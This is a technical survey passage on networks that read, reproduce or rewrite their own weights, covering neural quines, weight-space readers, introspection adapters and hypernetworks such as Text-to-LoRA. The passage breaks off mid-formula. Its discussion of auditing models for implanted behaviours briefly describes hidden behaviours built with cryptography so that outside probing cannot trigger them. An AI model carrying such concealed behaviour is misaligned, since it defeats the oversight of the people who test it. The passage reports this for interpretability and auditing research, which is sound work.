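# Neural networks that read their own weights and activations

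## What a network can be given about itself

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training sets them. An engineer can then save the numbers to a disk, plot them, or pass them to another program. That program can itself be a neural network, even the one the numbers came from. Researchers have trained small networks to output their own numbers, trained other networks to determine what an unfamiliar network does from its numbers alone, and trained language models to describe in plain English how further training has changed them. All of these experiments begin with a choice about what to put into the network, and the options are more limited than they seem.

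### Weights, activations and updates

A network's weights, which many papers call parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. For example, a layer with 10 inputs and 5 hidden units has 10 × 5 = 50 weights, because each unit multiplies every input by its own weight. The unit then adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The activations are the numbers that the network computes for a particular input, and this layer has five of them, one per unit. The weights stay the same while the network runs, but the activations change with the input.

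Large language models are transformers, a type of network that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the results of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Because information passes between layers through the stream, it is the natural place to read a model's activations.

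Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further, usually on narrower material. Subtract the old weights from the new ones and the remainder is the weight update, written ΔW, so that a matrix W₀ in the original becomes W₀ + ΔW. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which makes the update as big as the model: 175 billion numbers for GPT-3, the example that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, used to argue for something smaller. Their method leaves W₀ alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product serves as the update. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r, A is r by k, and for an input x the layer computes

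h = W₀x + BAx.

The rank r is small, sometimes one or two. B and A together hold r(d + k) numbers, where the full update would hold d × k. In the little layer above, a rank-1 update needs 15 numbers instead of 50. The reduction matters more for large matrices. For a square matrix 12,288 on a side, the width of GPT-3, a rank-4 update needs about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million. But the update can shift the layer's output along only r directions. A LoRA adapter consists of one such pair, B and A, for each matrix that the fine-tuning changes. The GPT-3 adapter that Hu and colleagues describe took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model.

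### The input-size problem

The simplest experiment, giving a network all of its weights as one input, is impossible for an ordinary layered network because it has more weights than inputs. A first layer with 10 inputs and 5 hidden units has 50 weights, 40 more than the input can hold. Widening the input to 50 does not help, because the layer then has 250 weights. In general, a first layer with n inputs and h hidden units has n × h weights, which exceeds n whenever h is more than one, and later layers add to the total. *Neural Network Quine* (Chang and Lipson, 2018) sets out this argument and a similar one for outputs: a last layer with A inputs and B outputs has A × B weights but only B places to write them. In practice the gap is very large. One image generator the paper considers uses 12 million weights to produce 784 pixels.

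This argument applies only if each input number has its own weights and the network gets a single pass. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so it can take in a list far longer than any of its layers is wide. The obstacle is then the amount of computation. A model of 8 billion weights, cut into rows of 4,096 numbers, would fill about two million positions in the reader's input. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read other networks row by row in this way. Those networks had about 2,000 weights each, and Kabra and colleagues expect the direct approach to become impractical beyond a few million. The argument also doesn't apply to a network that runs for many steps. In *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, Norton (2026) built a network of simple on-off units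 that outputs its own weights over many steps, and gave a computer-checked proof that it does.

### Six ways round it

Chang and Lipson's own solution was to ask for one weight at a time. The network receives the address of a weight and outputs the value stored there. A network that succeeds for every address is called a quine, after computer programs that print their own source code. Its weights are a fixed point, meaning that the procedure returns them unchanged. The address is a string of zeros with a single 1 marking the position, so a network with 20,100 weights needs an input 20,100 numbers long, which brings back the size problem. Chang and Lipson dealt with this by filling the first set of connections with fixed random numbers that the network does not have to reproduce. With 100 units on the receiving side, there are about two million of these numbers, so the trainable weights that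 the network does reproduce are only about one per cent of the total. A later design avoids long addresses by applying a tiny network, with four inputs and one output, to each weight in turn. *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (2022) adopts this design from earlier work.

A second option is to give the network a compressed summary of itself. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) compressed about 400,000 freshly trained weights in each of a set of image classifiers into seven vectors, one per weight matrix. A separate transformer then had to name which of 1,000 classes each classifier had learned to recognize. Its first guess was right 71.3% of the time. A summary like this keeps whatever helps answer the question used in training and may well lose the rest, so a reader's success on one question is little evidence that it will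 succeed on another.

To answer questions about what fine-tuning changed, a network can be given just the weight update. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) worked with adapters of 21.8 million numbers, about 0.3% of the size of Qwen3-8B, the open language model they were made for, which has roughly 8 billion weights. *LoRAcles* trains language models to take such adapters as input and answer questions about them, though the answers are prone to hallucination and cover only the most salient changes. Adapters are still awkward to read because infinitely many different pairs of the matrices B and A give the same update, as Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) point out in *W2T*.

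In mounting, the experimenter adds the update to the reader's own weights instead of supplying it as numbers to read, then asks the reader what is different. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, using an additional adapter trained only to make the altered model describe itself. Swadha and colleagues suggest why mounting should work better. An update affects a model's output only through the products of ΔW with the activations. A reader given ΔW as numbers has to learn to simulate those products, whereas a model running with the update computes them anyway. They tested whether readers could reconstruct the instruction document used to make an adapter. Mounted readers recovered 39–44% of the key instructions in documents not seen in training, compared with 22% for the best reader given only the numbers. With the wrong adapter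 mounted, the score fell to 1.3–1.5%, so the content came from the adapter. These conditions were favourable, however, because training had stored the documents in the adapters. When an adapter had learned only the behaviour, the trained readers recovered 1–2%.

Activations are the fifth thing a network can be given. The experimenter runs the target on some text, records vectors from its residual stream and inserts them into the reader's input at positions reserved for them, alongside a question in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer such questions. The vectors are short compared with the weights, and they are in a form that later layers of a transformer already use. But someone has to choose the text first, and activations recorded on a harmless prompt may contain no trace of a behaviour that the prompt does not trigger. Kabra and colleagues raise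 this objection in favour of using weights.

Last, a network can be given a description in words. Swadha and colleagues' experiments used documents of a few hundred to a few thousand words on how to handle some class of task. Reading one in its prompt can make a model behave much as an adapter would. A description works on any model, and a person can check it. But it contains only what its author knew or chose to write down, and because it isn't computed from the weights, it can be wrong about them if the author was.

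### Itself, a copy or an outsider

In this report, the target model is the network under study, and the reader is the network that reads the target's weights or activations. Papers often describe a model as explaining "itself" when the reader and the target have different weights, and that difference affects what a result can prove.

In the strict case, the reader and the target are the same network. A quine is one example, and a chatbot answering a question about its own habits is another. If the chatbot's answer is right, and it could not have guessed the answer from general knowledge about chatbots, then the model contains the information and can report it. This arrangement shows more about self-knowledge than any other. It is hard to train for because each step that improves the reader also changes the target. Chang and Lipson found that their loss function changed with every step, and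 settled for updating it once per pass through the weights.

Mounted readers almost fit the strict case. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) attach one trained adapter to many fine-tuned models so that each reports its own behaviour in words. With the adapter, a Qwen3 model of 14 billion weights correctly described 77.3% of implanted behaviours that the adapter had not seen in training. Without it, models of every size they tried correctly described fewer than 10%. The information was evidently in the weights, but the models could hardly report it without the adapter. It is harder to say whether the adapter released an existing ability or supplied a new one.

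A copy starts with the target's weights and is then trained separately. The reader in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) is a LoRA-fine-tuned copy of the model whose activations it receives. The target stays frozen, so it doesn't change while the copy trains, and the copy starts out representing information the same way the target does. This similarity seems to help, since *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that readers explained a target better the more closely they resembled it. That work also freezes the target and fine-tunes only the explainer, so its model explaining "itself" is strictly a copy. If a copy succeeds, this shows that the activations carry the information and that a very similar model can put it into words, but not that the original could. Failure doesn't show that the information is missing, because the copy may be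 unable to name a concept that is present in the activations.

An outsider is a model other than the target, like the readers trained by Atkinson and by Kabra and colleagues. Its success shows that the weights hold the information in a form that a reader can learn to extract, but not whether the target itself can use that information. The separation may help an auditor, because a fault that training put into the target is not automatically in the reader too. But the outsider has to learn the target's internal code from scratch, and so far that has taken large readers and small targets. Atkinson used a 400-million-weight transformer on classifiers with 1.2 million weights, and Kabra and colleagues used a 3-billion-weight model on targets with 2,000.

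The same care is needed when a network reproduces. In another of Norton's constructions, a fixed network holds a second network in its memory and runs it. The stored network builds a new copy of itself in every generation, while the fixed network keeps the same weights and is never copied.

None of these cases alone can show that a model has privileged access, meaning that it can learn something about itself that an equally capable outsider with the same evidence cannot. Showing this requires comparing the model with such an outsider. *Looking Inward* (2024) made such a comparison by training one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour.

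### Why read weights at all

Watching what a model does is much easier than reading its weights, but a behavioural test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The weights and the network's architecture together "fully specify its behavior over all possible input distributions", as Atkinson puts it. (For a chatbot that picks its words partly at random, they fix the probabilities.) Goel and colleagues gave models a hidden favourite topic that surfaced only on rare inputs, then had a judge score guesses at the topic on a five-point scale. Guesses based on the answers to 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38, while those from the altered model itself, with the describing adapter attached, averaged 4.76. Kabra and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which Draguns and colleagues (2024) used cryptography to build hidden behaviours that no efficient method of probing from outside can trigger.

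A network's weights determine its behaviour, but they are hard to read. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare them to the machine instructions of a compiled program, which are complete but which almost nobody can follow. A single weight means little until one knows what the units it connects respond to, units that interact may be several layers apart, and there are far too many weights to inspect by hand. Atkinson points out a circularity in training a network to read them, which is that the reader needs examples whose hidden properties are already known, but its purpose is to examine networks whose properties are unknown. Researchers usually respond by training the reader on test models with deliberately implanted behaviours, and hope that it also works on models without them.

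Researchers in this area study two questions. The first is what regularities a reader can detect in trained weights, and where a network ends up when a procedure keeps feeding it its own weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) treats trained weights as a new type of data, supplied by large public collections of models. The second question is about self-audit, or how far a model can find and report what training has put into it, including things its developers never intended. Finding regularities in the weights would not answer this second question, because an outsider might find a flaw there that the model itself never reports.

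## Networks trained to reproduce their own weights

Programmers wrote programs that print their own source code decades before anyone trained a neural network to do something similar. Kleene's recursion theorem, a 1938 result in the theory of computation, guarantees that such programs exist in every general-purpose programming language, because it lets a programmer write any computation as though the program had a copy of its own text. In practice, these programs use one piece of text twice. In Chang and Lipson's two-line Python example, one line stores a template of the whole program with a gap in it, and the other prints the template with a copy of the template in the gap. Without a technique like this, a program containing a full description of itself would also need a description of that description, and so on without end.

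A trained network has no obvious place to keep a template of itself. The weights that compute its output are also the values it has to output, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts all of them at once to reduce an error. Researchers have tried giving the network only a weight's address, so that it has to produce the value, and giving it both the address and the current value. Success means much less in the second design, because the network is given the value it has to output.

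### Recalling each weight from its address

Chang and Lipson's quine sees only the address. The network being trained is both reader and target, and training reduces what they call the self-replicating loss,

L = Σ (f(c) − θ_c)².

The sum runs over all addresses c, θ_c is the weight stored at address c, and f(c) is the network's output for that address. A perfect quine has a loss of zero. Each address has to be a long string of 0s with a single 1 because a network's output can change only by a limited amount when its input changes slightly. If addresses were plain numbers, the outputs for 500 and 501 would have to be close together, but neighbouring weights often have very different values.

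The best of the standard training algorithms tested, a variant of gradient descent called Adamax, cut the loss to about a third in 100 passes through the weights. Changing the weights at random and keeping the improvements took about 5,000 passes to reach the loss that plain gradient descent reached in 10.

The method that worked best was what Chang and Lipson call regeneration. The experimenter replaces all the network's weights with the network's own predictions of them, trains the network for one ordinary pass, and then repeats both steps. Replacing the weights this way leaves a quine unchanged, so one might hope that repeating it produces a quine.

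| Stage | Loss | Typical error per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.16 | 0.067 |
| After 100 passes with Adamax | 32.10 | 0.040 |
| After ten rounds of regeneration | 0.86 | 0.0065 |

A loss near zero does not by itself show that a network has learned to reproduce non-trivial weights, because a network whose weights are all 0 outputs the correct value, 0, for every address. Chang and Lipson call this trivial solution the zero quine, and regeneration rapidly converged to it when they left out the training passes. Even with those passes, overwriting tends to shrink the weights, which also shrinks the errors. They judged their best network to be non-trivial because its weights were about as large as a normal network's, but they did not report the error relative to the size of the weights. Relative error matters because an error of 0.0065 is small for a weight of 0.1 but larger than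 a weight of 0.005.

They also calculated a "self-replicating quotient", which compares the probability of a perfect copy through the replicator's own mechanism with the probability of one by chance. Assuming that a random network's outputs would spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, they got 6.44 after ordinary training and 10.06 after regeneration. Published estimates are below 0.69 for Penrose's 1959 self-copying tiles and at least 46 for animals. But both of the network's figures equal minus the natural logarithm of its mean squared error, so the measure also improves when the weights shrink and would be infinite for the zero quine.

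Training is difficult partly because there are as many constraints as weights. Requiring f(c) = θ_c for every address gives 20,100 equations in 20,100 unknown weights. Such a system typically has isolated solutions, if it has any, and here the all-zero network is the easiest one to reach.

Giving the network a second task rules out the zero solution, because a network whose weights are all zero can't perform it. Chang and Lipson trained a slightly larger quine, with 21,100 weights, to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Half of the 100 units in its first layer received the weight's address and the other half received the image. The training loss was the self-replicating loss plus a scaled-down classification loss. After 30 passes, the network classified 90.41% of the test images correctly, compared with 96.33% for an identical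 network trained only to classify.

The network lost those six points without becoming a working quine. The combined loss fell at first and then rose, because training improved classification but worsened replication, and with further training the self-replicating loss exploded. Regeneration didn't solve this, because every prediction now needed an image as well as an address, and random images did not work well. Chang and Lipson compare the result with animals, in which survival usually takes priority over reproduction. A simpler explanation is that every step towards better classification changes the weights, which are also the values the network must predict to replicate itself. Either way, the gap between 96.33% and 90.41% measures how much the two goals interfere during training. It doesn't show how much accuracy a network would lose by carrying a complete self-description, because this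 network never had one.

### Two networks small enough to solve by hand

If the network can see its weights' values, a very small case can be solved on paper. Take a network with a single weight w, which multiplies its input, so that f(x) = wx. Give it its own weight as the input and it outputs w × w. Self-application means replacing the weight with this output and repeating. (The replacement happens between runs, unlike in networks that change their weights while running.) Each round maps

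w → w².

A fixed point has to satisfy w = w², so the only ones are 0 and 1. Zero is stable, since every start between −1 and 1 ends up there. Starting from 0.9, for example, the weight goes to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and on towards 0. The fixed point at 1 is unstable because the slope of w² there is 2, so each round doubles a small error. Starting from 1.1, the weight goes to 1.21, 1.46, 2.14, 4.59, 21.1 and on to infinity.

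Now put two weights, a and b, in series, so that f(x) = abx, and write p for the product ab. This network multiplies whatever it receives by p. One round of self-application therefore turns a into pa and b into pb, and the new product is pa × pb, or

p → p³.

The pair comes back unchanged only if p, the product of the two weights, is 1 or both weights are 0. There are therefore infinitely many non-zero fixed points, such as 2 and 0.5 or 10 and 0.1, which together form the curve ab = 1. All of them are unstable, because each round triples a small error in p. A product of 0.99 becomes 0.97, then 0.91, 0.76, 0.44 and 0.09, and after six rounds it is below 0.001. If the product is −1, both weights change sign every round, so they return to their original values every second round.

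Self-training starts from the same numbers but uses them differently. The experimenter treats each weight as a training example whose input and correct answer are both the weight's current value, and takes an ordinary gradient step to reduce the squared error. For the one-weight network the error is w² − w, and the step changes w by

−2ηw²(w − 1),

where η is a small positive step size. Any positive weight below 1 now rises and any weight above 1 falls, so the fixed point at 1 has become stable. (A negative weight creeps up towards 0 and stops there.) For the two weights in series, the squared error is (p − 1)²(a² + b²), and small steps carry p to 1 from almost every starting pair. The fixed points that self-application runs away from are thus the ones on which self-training settles. Where a procedure settles when its target moves along with it is also a question for language models that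 learn to predict their own answers.

### Starting from random weights

In *Self-Replication in Neural Networks*, Gabor, Illium and colleagues (2019) compared how well suited several types of network are to self-replication. Their weightwise design is the tiny network with four inputs and one output mentioned earlier. For each weight, it receives the current value and three numbers for the weight's position: its layer, the unit it feeds, and its place among that unit's inputs. With two hidden layers of two units each, the network has 4 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 14 weights, so it can process them all in 14 runs.

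The aggregating design divides the weights into a few groups, averages each group and gives the network the averages. The network outputs a new number for each group, and every weight in the group takes that value. One round therefore removes all differences within a group, so only a network whose weights were already equal within each group can remain unchanged.

In the recurrent design, the network reads its weights one after another, outputs a new value at each step, and carries a memory from one step to the next. If the network is linear, each step multiplies this memory by the same recurrent weights. The effect of an early weight can therefore grow exponentially by the end of the list, so the outputs can easily become extremely large.

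Because computers round their arithmetic, experimenters count a network as a fixed point "up to ε" if every weight comes back within ε of its old value. With this definition, networks with random starting weights behave much like the two solved by hand. *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* reports that repeated self-application drives their weights to zero or to plus or minus infinity. Self-training usually turns them into non-zero fixed points, with errors no larger than 10⁻⁷. This result is the main evidence for Gabor and colleagues' argument that backpropagation, the method for computing gradients in a layered network, is the natural way to search for replicators.

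The size of the starting weights mostly determines how many self-application runs go to zero and how many diverge. In the two-weight network, if both weights start between −1 and 1, their product also lies in that range, and practically every run goes to zero. Larger starting weights would send more runs to infinity. Random starting weights almost never lie exactly on the curve ab = 1, and self-application pushes any that start near the curve away from it. Gabor, Illium and colleagues (2022) extended the work by studying where fixed points occur among all possible weight settings and estimating their basins of attraction, the sets of starting weights from which the procedure ends at a given fixed point.

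### Copying needs no self-knowledge

When p = 1, the network multiplies its input by 1, so it computes the identity function. It reproduces its own weights because it reproduces any input.

The same is true of the weightwise networks if they are linear and have no constant terms, as the basic ones are in *Constructing Organism Networks*. However many layers such a network has, its output is a fixed combination of its four inputs,

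αv + βl + γu + δe,

where v is the weight's value and l, u and e give its position. If α is 1 and the other three coefficients are 0, the network copies v and ignores the position. That makes four conditions on 14 weights, so the copying solutions form a ten-dimensional surface, a far larger target than the isolated points that an address-only quine has to hit. One can even write down a solution by hand: put a 1 on each of the three connections along one path from the value input to the output, and a 0 on every other connection. The only other exact replicators of this type are networks whose weights all follow a linear formula in their own positions, and the all-zero network is one of them.

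A network can therefore become a quine of this kind without receiving any of its own weights during training. If a linear network learns to return every number unchanged by training on random numbers, it will also return its own weights unchanged. Self-training teaches the same function, using the network's own weights as the training numbers. So the small errors of self-trained networks show, unsurprisingly, that gradient descent can find the identity function, but they are not evidence that the networks represent anything about themselves.

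Chang and Lipson's network can't use this shortcut, because it receives only a weight's address and has to produce the value from what its weights and the fixed random connections store. If its error were low relative to the size of its weights, it would contain a description of itself. This task is much harder, and the results on it are poor.

When a copying network is given another network's weights, it outputs those weights. An address-only quine has no input for another network's weights, so it always outputs its own, which makes it the only one of the two kinds of quine that reproduces in the biological sense.

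### Noise, populations and variation

The worked examples also show how noise affects a replicator. Suppose self-training has left the two-weight network with an error in p of 10⁻⁷. Self-application triples the error each round, so it passes 10⁻⁵ in the fifth round and is as large as p after about fifteen. Making the initial copy ten times more accurate adds only about two rounds.

Experimenters measure a replicator's robustness by adding noise to its weights, applying it to itself repeatedly, and counting the rounds for which it still reproduces its weights within a tolerance such as 10⁻⁵. In *Constructing Organism Networks*, replicators that had also learned to help with an addition task lasted longer on average than those in earlier studies, and some survived noise above 10⁻⁵, though the results varied widely. Replicators trained alongside a digit-recognition task lasted no longer than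 the earlier ones. "Robust" in these experiments means that the network decays slowly. Only further training, not self-application, returns a disturbed replicator to its original state.

Gabor and colleagues also let several networks interact, in what they call an artificial chemistry, to see what would emerge. The same two basic operations apply between networks. One network can overwrite another's weights with its outputs for them, or it can train on the other's weights as examples. Either operation has little effect when the network is a perfect copier, because overwriting a neighbour leaves the neighbour as it was, and training on the neighbour's weights teaches the same identity function as training on its own. Perfect copiers therefore can't take over a population by turning the others into copies of themselves, and any interesting behaviour has to come from networks that copy imperfectly.

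In *Constructing Organism Networks*, every connection in a larger network is itself a small network, called a particle network, with a fifth input for the task. The particle must multiply this input by some number, as an ordinary weight would, and also reproduce its own weights. When the larger network learned to add two numbers, all of its particles became replicators. When it learned to classify MNIST digits, shrunk to 15 × 15 pixels, it got more than 80% of the test images right, but only about a quarter of the particles became replicators.

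Those replicators were mostly attached to the nearly blank edges of the images. Deleting all of them hardly changed the accuracy, while deleting the other particles destroyed it. The particles seem to have learned to replicate where they mattered little to the task. Yet a linear particle could both replicate and do the task perfectly, since replicating fixes the coefficients on its first four inputs but lets the fifth take any value. The conflict therefore seems to come from the training, which alternated between the two goals. Training on one goal first and then switching to the other was worse, because it badly disturbed what the particles had already learned.

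Natural selection needs variation, which perfect copying would not provide. Randazzo, Versari and Mordvintsev (2021), in *Recursively Fertile Self-replicating Neural Agents*, looked for replicators that can vary and still reproduce. *Constructing Organism Networks* describes their training method, which uses a "sink loss". The experimenter takes a slightly altered version of the network, applies it to itself to produce a child, and uses the child as the training target instead of the network's own weights. This encourages varied offspring.

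The curve ab = 1 is a small example of how networks can vary and still reproduce. A mutation that changes the weights from 2 and 0.5 to 4 and 0.25 gives a different network that reproduces just as well, and its descendants inherit the change. A mutation from 2 and 0.5 to 2 and 0.49 lowers the product to 0.98, and within six rounds of self-application the descendants' weights shrink almost to zero. Lineages can therefore drift only along the curve. A useful replicator would need a similar surface on which the networks also differ in what they can do. Chang and Lipson had this in mind when they proposed self-replication as a way to improve AI by natural selection.

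### How much of the machinery reproduces

Even a perfect neural quine would rely on outside processes for most of its reproduction. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) argues that such quines are hard to call true self-replicators because they depend on outside mechanisms for copying and training, which the network does not produce. In Chang and Lipson's experiments, an ordinary program generates the 20,100 addresses, runs the network once for each, and writes the outputs into place. The offspring would also need the same fixed random numbers, which the network does not output.

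Chang and Lipson answer with John von Neumann's argument from the 1940s that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself, a mechanism that copies descriptions, and a way of embedding that mechanism in the machine. They assign these roles to the address system, the function the network computes, and the random connections. But assigning the roles doesn't change the fact that the address system and the random connections come from outside the network in every generation.

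Norton's network of on-off units follows von Neumann's plan more closely. The stored network in his smaller construction has 143 units. It reads a description of itself twice, once to build the described units in the next section of memory and once to copy the description. Then it transfers control to the network it has built. As in the two-line Python program, the same text serves both as instructions and as something to copy. The copies fill the sections of memory one by one, and once every section holds a copy, the system repeats in a cycle.

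Errors don't build up in this design either. Each unit outputs 0 or 1 depending on whether a sum of whole numbers reaches a threshold, so a disturbance smaller than one half doesn't change the output. The next step therefore starts from exact values, whereas a trained quine passes its error on to its offspring. Norton also built a stored general-purpose computer that reproduces, taking about 96 billion steps per generation. With random noise of standard deviation up to 0.05 in every sum, a whole generation stays exact with a probability above 99.9%. Even here, the fixed network that runs the stored ones remains outside machinery, and Norton designed all of these networks unit by unit, without training. The trained networks he surveys output only approximations of their own weights.

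## Networks that generate or rewrite weights

A perfect quine outputs the weights it already has, so by itself it never learns anything. Researchers have had more practical success with networks that output different weights. Some of these networks rewrite their own weights while they run, and others generate weights for a separate network, sometimes from only a one-sentence description of its task.

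### A matrix that rewrites itself

In 1992 and 1993 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a network that could read and change any of its own weights while running. Special output units gave a weight's address as a binary number, and special input units received the value stored there. Fifteen binary digits could replace each of Chang and Lipson's 20,100-number addresses. Such short addresses are enough here because the network only has to look a value up, whereas a quine has to compute it.

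The matrix in Schmidhuber's design rewrites itself, so it also needs no separate network with fixed weights to program it. In a "fast weight programmer", one network keeps rewriting another's weights as inputs arrive, but the first network's own weights stay fixed. If a third network rewrites those, the third network's weights are fixed instead. Few people tested Schmidhuber's idea in practice until 2022, when *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (by Irie, Schlag and colleagues, including Schmidhuber) replaced the addresses with an update that can change the whole matrix at once.

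Call the matrix W and its input x. Each step begins with an ordinary multiplication,

y, k, q, β = Wφ(x),

where φ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. The result has four parts: the layer's output y, a key k, a query q and a learning rate β. The matrix then processes the key and the query in the same way as the input,

v̄ = Wφ(k) and v = Wφ(q),

and updates itself by the delta rule:

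W ← W + σ(β)(v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k).

Here σ squeezes β into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid the same shape as W. The delta rule is an old learning rule that changes weights in proportion to the gap between their current output and the output they should give. W currently returns v̄ for the key, and it should return v. A training set would normally supply v, but here W produces it. The network therefore reads its own weights, though only through what they return for two vectors it produces, not as a list.

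A matrix with two inputs and one output is small enough to update by hand. It has six rows, one each for the output and the learning rate and two each for the key and the query. If φ(x) = (0.5, 0.5), the weights below give y = 1, k = (1.1, 0), q = (0, 1.1) and β = 0, so φ(k) is about (0.75, 0.25), φ(q) is about (0.25, 0.75) and σ(β) is 0.5.

| Row of W | Weights before | v̄ (for the key) | v (for the query) | Weights after |
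|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2, 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.625, −0.125 |
| Key, first number | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1, 1.1 |
| Key, second number | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Query, first number | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Query, second number | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1, 1.1 |
| Learning rate | 1, −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.625, −1.125 |

In the output row, v − v̄ is −1, so its weights change by 0.5 × −1 × (0.75, 0.25). If the same input arrives again, the layer outputs 0.75 instead of 1. The learning-rate row has changed too, so the matrix's next update to itself will have a strength of 0.44 instead of 0.5.

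Since v − v̄ equals W(φ(q) − φ(k)), the weights don't change when W returns the same output for the key and the query. An all-zero matrix always does this, so zero is a fixed point here, as it was for the quines. Each updated column of W is a linear combination of the old columns, so every later column is a combination of the initial ones. Gradient descent trains only those initial values in this layer.

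To test whether self-modification helps, Irie and colleagues compared the matrix with DeltaNet, a fast weight programmer whose programming part stays fixed. On sorting photographs into five new classes after seeing five examples of each, the self-modifying matrix got 61.4% right and DeltaNet 62.7%. The matrix did better when the task switched without warning from handwritten characters to photographs, scoring 53.3% after the switch against DeltaNet's 50.4%. In a third test, one agent learned six video games. On levels it hadn't trained on, the matrix scored 20.0 on a normalized scale, compared with 18.6 for DeltaNet and 15.3 for the same matrix with self-modification switched off. Only the lead over the switched-off version exceeds the spread between runs and test levels. Wiping the accumulated changes every 50 steps lowered the score to 16.1, so the agent was using changes it had made much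 earlier.

In the games, the learning rates varied with the input between 0.50 and 0.65, and Irie and colleagues found it hard to interpret them any further. They also warn that nothing guarantees the modifications to the matrix will keep serving the objective it was trained for. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) later replaced a transformer's attention layers with the matrix, so that a learning procedure for a stream of tasks could develop inside the weights. This makes the procedure more flexible, but it isn't written down in a form a person could read.

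### Hypernetworks

A hypernetwork outputs the weights of another network, usually a larger one. Ha, Dai and Le (2016) introduced the name in *HyperNetworks* and trained both networks together. Their hypernetwork receives a short vector for each layer of the main network and outputs that layer's weights. The main network runs with those weights, and the gradient of its error passes back through them into the hypernetwork, so training requires no examples of good weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* notes that this distinguishes hypernetworks from generative models of weights, which learn to imitate a collection of already trained networks.

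In one test, a hypernetwork generated a layer of 12,544 weights for a network that reads handwritten digits. The network classified 99.24% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.28% when the layer was trained in the ordinary way. The hypernetwork generated the layer from a vector of only four numbers but had 4,240 weights of its own, so the method stored about a third as many numbers as the layer contained. Because there was only one layer to generate, the four numbers did not need to carry any information.

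In another experiment, Ha and colleagues gave the hypernetwork the coordinates of each weight instead of a vector for the layer. It learned to generate weights that approximately followed the convolutional pattern, in which a network applies the same small filter all over an image, even though they had not built that pattern in. They also had a hypernetwork adjust the weights of a recurrent network at every time step. Generating whole matrices took too much memory, so the hypernetwork rescaled the rows of a fixed matrix instead. The recurrent network still came close to the best results of the time at predicting text character by character.

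### From a task description to an adapter

Writing all the weights of a large language model would take an impractically large hypernetwork, but writing a LoRA adapter is feasible. In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI (2025) built a hypernetwork that writes an adapter from a description of a task. A separate model turns the description into a vector. The hypernetwork takes that vector, along with vectors marking which part of the language model to adapt, and outputs the adapter's matrices A and B for each part in one pass.

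The training set had 479 tasks, each with a description and 128 examples of inputs and correct answers. According to *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, the description for a set of mathematical word problems talked of "mathematical reasoning" and of working through the data to a final outcome. It gave no worked example. Training compared the adapted model's answers with the correct ones and adjusted only the hypernetwork. The language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, stayed frozen. The same summary reports average accuracy on benchmarks outside the training tasks:

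| Mistral-7B-Instruct with | Ten benchmarks | Eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| No adapter, task description in the prompt | 60.6% | – |
| One adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3% | 71.9% |
| Text-to-LoRA | 67.7% | 73.9% |
| A separate adapter trained for each benchmark | – | 75.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the target task still scores higher than Text-to-LoRA, but by less than two points, and it needs training data for that task, which Text-to-LoRA does not. Most of the improvement doesn't require tailoring the adapter to the task. On the eight benchmarks, the shared adapter provides 11.9 of the 15.8 points that task-specific training adds. Tailoring the adapter to the task description adds another two points. The description does have some effect, since Charakorn and colleagues got lower scores when they supplied descriptions that didn't match the task.

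The hypernetwork can also be trained to reproduce existing adapters. Trained this way, it could store nine adapters without loss of performance, and hundreds with some loss of detail. But it generalized worse than when it was trained on the correct answers, averaging 61.8% on unseen tasks rather than 66.3%, according to The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training*.

A likely reason is that A and B are not unique, since different pairs can give the same product BA. *LoRAGen* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared a representative adapter with 111 others made for the same language model. Tasks with similar descriptions tended to have similar products, but how similar the tasks were had almost no relation to how similar the separate matrices A and B were. A hypernetwork trained to copy A and B therefore has partly arbitrary targets. Huang and colleagues trained their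 generator to match the product instead. On tasks from its training set, it reached 96.0% of the performance of task-specific adapters for one model and 72.7% for another. On seven unseen tasks it scored 40.2%, which was still nearly 5% better than the competing methods.

### From a document to an adapter

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork to put the facts in a document into an adapter, so that the model can answer questions about the document when it is no longer in the prompt. The model can't guess these facts from its general abilities, whereas a task description tells it what kind of work to do.

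The usual way to do this is context distillation, a form of fine-tuning in which a model learns to imitate itself. One copy sees the document c and a question x, the other sees only the question, and training pulls the second copy's answers y towards the first's. Doc-to-LoRA replaces the separate training run for each document with one hypernetwork H trained on millions of documents. It minimizes

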